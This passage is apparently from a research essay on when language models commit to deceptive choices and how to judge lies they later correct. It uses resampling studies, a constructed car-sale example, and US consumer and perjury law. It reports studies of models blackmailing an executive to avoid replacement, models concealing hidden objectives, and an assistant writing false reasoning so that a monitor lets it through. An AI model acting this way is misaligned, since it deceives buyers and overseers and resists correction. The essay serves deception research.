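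In the median decision, the action settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. The researchers could identify where the model announced its choice in 753 of the 1,276 decisions. In 99.87% of these, the action had settled before the announcement, with a median lead of 523 tokens. A monitor that waited for the model to state its choice would usually detect it only after the action had settled.

Part of this lead may come from how an announcement is defined, since the model can state its choice early and then mention another direction only to reject it. In 63% of decisions, the model had also mentioned some candidate move by the time its preference settled, so its choice was not entirely hidden before the announcement.

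The preference formed gradually. On average, it switched six times before settling, and the probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Even when the model gave the eventual move a probability above 0.9, its preference had an 8.9% chance of switching later.

The written reasoning also strongly influenced the move. When Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that matched the prompt. Steering the activations in the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no better than steering in a random direction. Replacing those activations entirely produced it in 20.8% of cases at best.

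#### Forcing an answer and resampling the rest

Forcing an answer measures something different from resampling. Suppose a car seller almost always remembers its commission near the end of its reasoning and then conceals the fault. If forced to answer before that point, it might disclose the fault, although nearly every natural continuation would end in concealment. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 20 solutions to maths problems. Calculations changed the forced answer most, while sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence under resampling.

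Forcing an answer in the middle of reasoning also adds text that may partly create the choice rather than reveal one already made. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model is told to secretly pick a number, replies "DONE", and later has to reveal the number. If the software always takes the most probable token until the final question, every run has the same text and the same internal state up to then. Sampling the last reply at random can still produce different numbers, so the model had not fixed a number beforehand. In the grid world, however, the choice forced at the last point tested always matched the actual move, so the question does not seem to distort the choice by then.

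Forced answers can also reveal sharp changes in confidence. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made models answer after each sentence of their reasoning about maths, logic and science. For gpt-oss-20b on competition maths, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of this rise depended mainly on the model. It came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. Changing a fifth of the numbers in the reasoning before the rise left gpt-oss-20b's answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for changes after it. The study excluded problems the model could already solve without reasoning, which makes a visible change more likely.

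The same model, gpt-oss-20b, settled sharply on maths answers and gradually on moves in a grid, and only 16.0% of its deceptive runs had a sharp jump. The methods differ, but these results give little support to the idea that a model always makes its decision at one kind of place.

### Early choices and gradual ones

Some choices are largely settled before the reasoning begins. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would refuse a request. The probes had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.95 using only the activation at the first token of reasoning, while the token itself was almost useless for prediction.

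They then sampled eight responses from each of several prefixes and measured disagreement as 4*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of responses that refuse. This is 0 when all responses agree and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, roughly what a 95-to-5 split gives. About 74% of the passages where the text seemed to change sides came when the outcome was already at least 95% settled. These results concern refusal, which a model can often decide from the request alone, and they fit the earlier finding by Esakkiraja and colleagues that probes can predict tool use before any reasoning.

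For factual questions, when a model commits to an answer depends on difficulty. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, could read a model's final answer from its activations far earlier than a monitor could infer it from the text, especially on easy questions that required only recall. But an answer that is available early can still change. In the arithmetic tasks of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but they became less accurate when interrupted mid-reasoning and reached a stable correct answer only near the end.

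Other choices build up without any decisive sentence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. The paper selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without ever mentioning the hint. It then removed the hint, gave the model increasing amounts of this reasoning, and resampled the rest 100 times. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no spike at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider; the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with a hint. If a model deceived in this way, marking any single sentence as the decision would be arbitrary.

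Deceptive choices may also be less stable than honest ones. When Yuan and colleagues forced the model to answer after each sentence of its reasoning, the stretches that favoured deception were shorter than those that favoured honesty, even in runs that ended in deception. Resampling the reasoning or rewording the dilemma also reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. A model may therefore still change its answer after a commitment point.

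### A high chance of deceiving is not a reason to deceive

The resampling experiments on deception do not test for intention in the formal sense. Merrill and Srivastava label the model's behavior deceptive when it does not match the facts of the setting, and they acknowledge that these labels do not track intent. In the maze, even an honest mistake about the route counts as deceptive. The prompt lists the shortest directions, which makes a mistake less likely, but the model could still misread them.

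The prompts also supply much of the motive. The investment adviser's prompt gives it the goal of maximising commissions, and the car seller must choose between actions named "disclose" and "conceal". Shkolnikov compares such cases to a person reading out a misleading script, where the deceptive strategy comes from the script. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a goal from a prompt can still be the reason for an act, but researchers have to show that the model deceives because of that goal.

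The reasons a model writes down are not enough to show what caused its decision. Macar and colleagues resampled reasoning in which four models, facing replacement, decided to blackmail an executive. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on whether the model went on to blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The stated wish to survive therefore seems not to have driven the blackmail, though Macar and colleagues caution that their method cannot examine internal representations.

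As in the earlier tests of intention, an experimenter would have to change what deception achieves. Suppose that for each of two AI car sellers, the probability of concealing a fault rises from 20% to 80% at sentence 12 of its reasoning. The experimenter then reruns both with a buyer who has already signed the contract. The first seller now conceals the fault in 10% of runs, and the second still does so in 80%. Both originally committed at the same sentence, but only the first was concealing the fault to make the sale.

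## False statements that are later corrected

An assistant can call a faulty car "sound" and admit the fault a few sentences later. If the buyer did something in between, such as leaving a phone number, the correction came too late to prevent the false statement from having an effect.

### A constructed example: the lie that wins a lead

In this invented version of the car sale, the dealer pays the assistant for leads instead of sales. A car is faulty with probability 0.1, and the assistant observes its condition. It first tells the buyer that the car is "sound" or "faulty". The buyer leaves contact details, worth 1 to the assistant, only if the assistant says "sound". The assistant can then send a second message, and the buyer decides whether to buy based on the latest message. A sale earns the assistant nothing extra, but it loses 3 if it sells a faulty car without admitting the fault,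 because the buyer complains.

| Policy | Payoff for a sound car | Payoff for a faulty car | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "sound", then correct it if the car is faulty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest throughout | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Say "sound" and let the lie stand | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0.7 |

Suppose the assistant lies and then corrects itself, and the model includes both of the buyer's decisions, whether to leave their details and whether to buy. The honest policy earns 0.9, but it would earn 1, as much as the assistant's actual policy, if the buyer were guaranteed to leave their details when the car is faulty. The assistant therefore intentionally causes the buyer of a faulty car to leave their details. This is deception, because the buyer acts at that moment as they would if they had observed that the car was sound, and the assistant knows it is faulty.

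Now suppose the model includes only the purchase decision. By then the buyer has heard the correction, correctly believes that the car is faulty and declines it, so the assistant does not deceive the buyer. A modeller could keep the contact details as a chance variable, with the buyer leaving them out of habit on hearing the word "sound". The assistant would still intentionally cause the buyer to leave them, but this would not be deception, because deception requires a decision by the target and the buyer's only decision in this model is the purchase.

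The calculation above treats the two statements as one policy, since each row of the table covers both, and it still finds that the assistant deceives. The first statement is also deceptive when judged separately, because the assistant would lose the contact details if it changed only that statement to "faulty". If the assistant withheld only the correction, its expected utility would fall to 0.7, and guaranteeing that the buyer declines would restore it to 1. The assistant therefore intentionally causes the buyer to decline, but the buyer has a true belief when they do so.

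| How the modeller treats the two statements | Model includes the contact details and the purchase | Model includes only the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| As one policy | Deceives | Does not deceive |
| As separate decisions | Deceives, with the first statement | Does not deceive |

With the lie told twice, grouping the statements changed the verdict. Here the verdict depends on which of the buyer's decisions the model includes.

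### When the buyer reads everything first

Suppose instead that both statements arrive in one email, and the buyer reads the whole email before acting. The assistant now gets no contact details by calling a faulty car "sound" and then correcting the statement. Its expected utility is 0.9, the same as under the honest policy, so it intends nothing relative to that policy. The buyer also never acts on a false belief.

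The verdict is the same as in the model with only the purchase, but the reason is different. Here the buyer waited, while in the earlier case the buyer acted early and the modeller left that out. An assessor can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the buyer submitted their details before or after the correction arrived.

Chat software often displays words as the model produces them, so some readers may act before a reply is finished. If a share *q* of buyers leave their details before reaching the correction, lying and then correcting the lie earns 0.9 + 0.1*q*. With *q* = 0.2, the assistant earns 0.92 and deceives the buyer in 2% of conversations.

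Buyers may also miss the correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that language models often mix agreement with disagreement when they correct a user's false claim, so the reader may not notice the correction. The study concerns users' errors, not the model's own, but buyers could similarly miss a vague admission that "there may be one or two things to look at". If a share *m* of buyers miss the correction and buy the faulty car, the assistant earns 1 − 0.3*m*. Lying is no longer worthwhile once more than a third of them miss it. The assistant does not intentionally cause these sales, since it loses 3 on each one, so under the definition it deceives them only about the contact details, even though they end up with faulty cars.

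### The first contact in consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), which enforces the US federal ban on deceptive business practices, considers a seller's whole course of dealing, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". But its policy statement also says that a seller who makes the first contact through a deceptive practice may break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth. The guidance on bait advertising in the Code of Federal Regulations (*16 CFR Part 238*) applies the same rule to the first contact or interview. On this approach, the details of the first contact belong in the model.

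Courts have not always followed it. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Financial Freedom Processing, Incorporated*, Judge Higginbotham (2013) reviewed a case against three companies that promised to eliminate 30% to 60% of customers' credit card debt in as little as 18 to 36 months. Two of their websites claimed that most clients completed the programme in that time, when at most 24% did. The trial court considered everything the companies had disclosed up to the point of purchase and ruled in their favour.

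The appeals court called this analysis "dubious", because other courts had held that "each advertisement must stand on its own merits". It upheld the judgment anyway, because the FTC had not clearly raised the objection and there was enough evidence that reasonable consumers were no longer deceived when they signed up. One of the three judges was not sure that the trial court had made a mistake. The decision is unpublished and has little force as precedent, but the disagreement is the same as the one over the car buyer's two decisions.

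### Planned and unplanned corrections

Different assistants can produce the same conversation, in which the assistant falsely answers "sound" and later admits the fault. One might plan the correction from the start because it wants the sales lead but not a complaint later. Another might misread the inspection report, then notice its mistake on a second look. A third might lie in the hope that nobody finds out, then admit the fault when the buyer mentions bringing a mechanic.

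An experimenter can tell them apart by resampling the conversation from just after the false statement, using the method of *The Point of No Return*. The table gives invented results for the three assistants.

| Assistant | Corrections in 50 continuations | Corrections in 50 if the buyer mentions a mechanic | Calls faulty cars "sound" when it already has the buyer's details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to correct | 49 | 49 | Almost never |
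| Misreads the report, then rechecks it | 40 | 41 | As often as before |
| Hopes to escape notice | 3 | 46 | Almost never |

A high correction rate just after the false statement is consistent with a plan, but also with an honest assistant that catches its own mistakes. The last column distinguishes the two, because only the planner's false statement depends on what it gains. The column with the mechanic identifies the assistant that corrects itself to avoid exposure.

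If a correction follows a lie with probability *c*, the assistant's expected utility is 0.7 + 0.3*c*, which exceeds the 0.9 for honesty only when *c* is more than two-thirds. The assistant that hopes to escape notice corrects itself about 6% of the time, so its expected utility is about 0.72. Because honesty would have given it higher utility, it seems to intend nothing relative to the honest policy, which would clear the worst of the three assistants.

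The subjective definition of intention requires us to use the assistant's own beliefs, which changes the answer. Suppose it expects a complaint about only one in ten uncorrected sales. By its own estimate, letting the lie stand is then worth 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.97, so it intentionally causes the buyer to leave their details and deceives them. An assessor who uses the actual penalties instead of the ones the assistant expects can therefore miss a lie that rests on a miscalculation.

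#### Asking the assistant afterwards

If an assessor asks an assistant whether it had planned to correct itself, the answer may be unreliable, because a model can report a choice that it had not made beforehand. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a secret-number game. When he ran a version of the game on two models, their reported choices were spread across the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

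He also let the sampling routine pick an option and left it in the text. In about 99% of cases, the models' later preference followed that option, and their explanations justified it. He uses the term *deferred commitment* for treating such a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. An assistant that writes "I was always going to tell you about the engine" may be explaining a correction that was not yet determined when it lied. A plan written in its private reasoning before the lie is better evidence of an earlier choice, because the plan is part of the input for everything that follows.

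### How often models take back a false answer

Models, at least small ones, seem to correct few of their mistakes. This matters because a high correction rate would tell us little about planning if models corrected nearly all their mistakes anyway. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied *retraction*, which they define as a model acknowledging, unprompted and immediately after answering, that its answer is wrong. They collected false answers that a model had produced itself, such as naming Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City. They kept only cases where the model contradicted its answer when asked separately about the person's birthplace or profession, so it had the knowledge to correct itself. Then they put the answer back after the question and let the model continue.

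| Model | False answers retracted, questions about birthplace and profession | False answers retracted, questions about the children of little-known parents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Between 77% and 99% of the answers that models retracted were wrong, depending on the model and the questions.

Yang and Jia then looked for what distinguishes the retracted answers. They trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on three unrelated sets of questions, and treated the probes' score as the model's momentary belief about its answer. The probes were poor at predicting whether these answers were correct but much better at predicting whether the model would retract them. So the models mostly did not retract false answers that they "believed" while writing, even though they gave the right facts when asked separately.

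Steering supported this explanation. When the experimenters pushed the activation at the last token of the answer towards "incorrect", the models took back more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. Steering the other way nearly eliminated retractions. Part of the effect came from what the model wrote next. Without steering, Llama stopped straight after its answer in 74% of the questions about birthplace and profession. With steering towards "incorrect", it almost never stopped there and tended to add facts, such as the birthplace, that could expose the mistake. Training the models to retract wrong answers worked mainly by making their momentary beliefs more accurate.

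None of these models had anything to gain from a false answer, so their retractions were unplanned and the rates are a useful baseline. A sales assistant that took back 98% of its false statements about faulty cars would be retracting far more often than these models do when they make mistakes. The comparison is rough because the three models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones may catch more of their errors.

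In these results, a false answer that a model never retracts often looks like an honest mistake. If the probe does measure belief, the model holds the same false belief as its reader, and the third condition for deception fails. An assessor who relied on the model's answers to separate questions would instead conclude that it knew the truth and withheld it.

### Falsehoods the buyer never sees

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often write a wrong answer and then something like "Wait, no". An assistant of this kind might write "the report lists no faults" in its private reasoning, reread the report, and tell the buyer that the car is faulty. The buyer never sees the false sentence. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its utility. The only path from the false sentence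 to the buyer runs through the message, which is true. So the assistant does not deceive the buyer, even if the modeller treats every reasoning token as a decision.

But the dealer may run a monitor that reads the reasoning and decides whether to block the reply. If the assistant falsely writes "I have checked the brakes" in its reasoning so that the monitor lets the reply through, it deceives the monitor, whatever the buyer later hears. Correcting the claim in the reply comes too late if the monitor has already decided.

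### Admissions made to someone else

The reverse can also happen, with the buyer hearing only the lie and another reader hearing the truth. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model answered a factual question, wrongly in half the cases, and then answered honestly when the user asked whether that answer was true. They deliberately trained it on the wrong answers as well as the admissions.

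Li and colleagues tested the model on long tasks in which its instructions gave it a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. When asked directly, the original model never admitted to having a hidden objective. The trained model admitted it almost every time, and almost never claimed to have one when it didn't. Follow-up questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. In 2025, OpenAI also published work on training models to confess.

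In a causal model, the interrogator's decision and the user's decision are separate variables, and the admission has an arrow only into the interrogator's, so the travellers still get the expensive flights. Li and colleagues found no significant change in how often the trained model completed its hidden objective or got past a monitor. Similarly, an assistant that calls a faulty car "sound" and admits the fault to the dealer's auditor still deceives the buyer, unless the auditor tells the buyer before the buyer acts.

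Such admissions can reduce the reward for lying, but only if someone acts on them. Suppose the auditor questions the assistant about one conversation in five and deletes any contact details the assistant obtained by lying. Lying and then correcting the lie would still earn 0.98, compared with 0.9 for honesty.

An admission may also not refer to a particular false statement. The trained model reported its assigned objective whether or not it had carried it out, and the models completed the hidden objectives in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. The transcript is better evidence for an auditor who wants to know whether a particular buyer was told a lie.

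### Standards that treat the correction differently

Some definitions apply to each assertion at the moment the speaker makes it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses the term *semantic deception* for issuing a false proposition. By this standard, saying "sound" is deceptive whatever the assistant says later, and even if nobody acts on it. The standard requires no causal model, but it doesn't distinguish a lie from an honest error. Traditional definitions of lying require an intention to deceive as well, so the assistant that misread the report didn't lie. These definitions also apply at the moment of speaking, so a planned lie is still a lie after the assistant corrects it.

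The survey itself prefers a *functional* definition, which drops intention and looks at effects. It adapts an approach from the study of animal signals. At a given time, a signal is deceptive if:

- the receiver's action brings the sender an actual or potential benefit;
- the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes;
- the receiver's belief differs from the sender's own.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a similar account for a similar reason. It is still unclear whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models, and researchers who study animals face the same difficulty.

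The assistant's first statement meets all three conditions, since the buyer reasonably leaves details that benefit the assistant. The correction does not, because the buyer then believes what the assistant believes. In the survey, *sustained deception* refers only to longer interactions in which the receiver's beliefs persistently differ from reality in ways that benefit the sender. A promptly corrected lie is therefore a deceptive signal but not sustained deception.

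This definition needs no reference policy, so it avoids the puzzle about the assistant that would have earned more by being honest, but it must separate deception from falsehoods that are useful by accident. The survey treats a false output as strategic if it becomes more likely as its benefit grows, recurs in similar situations, and measurably changes what the receiver does. Testing the first condition requires changing what the falsehood achieves, which is close to the behavioural test of intention.

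Benchmarks can be more lenient. The *AgentDecept* rule disregards corrected events, so the assistant that wins the lead and then admits the fault would pass. The table applies these standards to the three assistants, assuming that the one hoping to escape notice never corrects itself and expects few complaints.

| Standard | Plans to correct | Misreads, then corrects | Hopes to escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
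| Formal definition, with both of the buyer's decisions | Deceives | Does not | Deceives |
| Formal definition, with only the purchase | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| Any false assertion | Deceives | Deceives | Deceives |
| Functional definition | Deceives | Does not | Deceives |
| Uncorrected events only | Does not | Does not | Deceives |

If the model includes only the purchase, even the assistant that never corrects itself does not count as deceptive, because its goal was the lead and not the sale. This is a good reason to reject that model for this assistant.

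### Recantation in law

Under Section 1623 of the U.S. Code, *False declarations before grand jury or court*, a witness who knowingly makes a false material statement under oath in a US federal proceeding can go to prison for up to five years. A witness who admits the falsehood in the same continuous proceeding cannot be prosecuted under the section if, at the time of the admission, the statement has not substantially affected the proceeding or it has not become clear that the falsehood has been or will be exposed. The section itself joins these last two conditions with "or".

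According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*, several appeals courts read the "or" as requiring the witness to meet both conditions, while the Eighth Circuit accepts either. The witness must also admit the falsehood unambiguously. A request to clarify earlier testimony is not enough, and a model's hedged correction would not be either.

The statute covers sworn testimony and not car sales, but its conditions fit the example well:

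| When the assistant admits the fault | If both conditions must hold | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Before the buyer acts, with no sign of exposure | Protected | Protected |
| After the buyer leaves details, with no sign of exposure | Not protected | Protected |
| Before the buyer acts, but after they mention a mechanic | Not protected | Protected |
| After both | Not protected | Not protected |

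The stricter reading does not protect the planner, because the correction comes after the lie has had its effect. Nor does it protect the assistant that confesses only when the mechanic is on the way. Under either reading, it does not matter whether the witness planned the correction.

The timing of a correction can also depend on other people. In *613 F.2d 1029*, Judge Robinson considered the case of David Moore, who had asked to return to a grand jury to retract his testimony. Prosecutors refused. The trial court dismissed the charges, and the government appealed. The Department of Justice advises prosecutors to grant a timely request to recant, but allows them to refuse one made after the falsehood has become obvious.

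The older perjury statute, Section 1621, has no such bar, and a recantation matters only as evidence of whether the witness originally meant to testify falsely. Under Section 1623, prosecutors need not prove which of a witness's contradictory sworn statements was false, but the witness has a defence if they believed each statement when they made it. The assistant that misread the report and then reread it would have this defence.

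Developers who penalise false statements in training face a similar choice about how heavily to penalise a lie that is later corrected. If a corrected lie carries no penalty, the assistant benefits from lying to get the lead. If it carries the same penalty as an uncorrected one, an assistant that has already lied has no reason to correct the lie. In the car example, suppose a lie corrected after the buyer has acted carries a penalty *k*. The assistant gains 1 − *k* from lying about a faulty car and correcting it, compared with 0 for honesty and −2 for letting the lie stand. Any penalty between 1 and 3 therefore makes honesty the best option, while still making it better to correct a lie than to let it stand. A lie corrected before the buyer acts wins no lead, so it needs no penalty to deter it.
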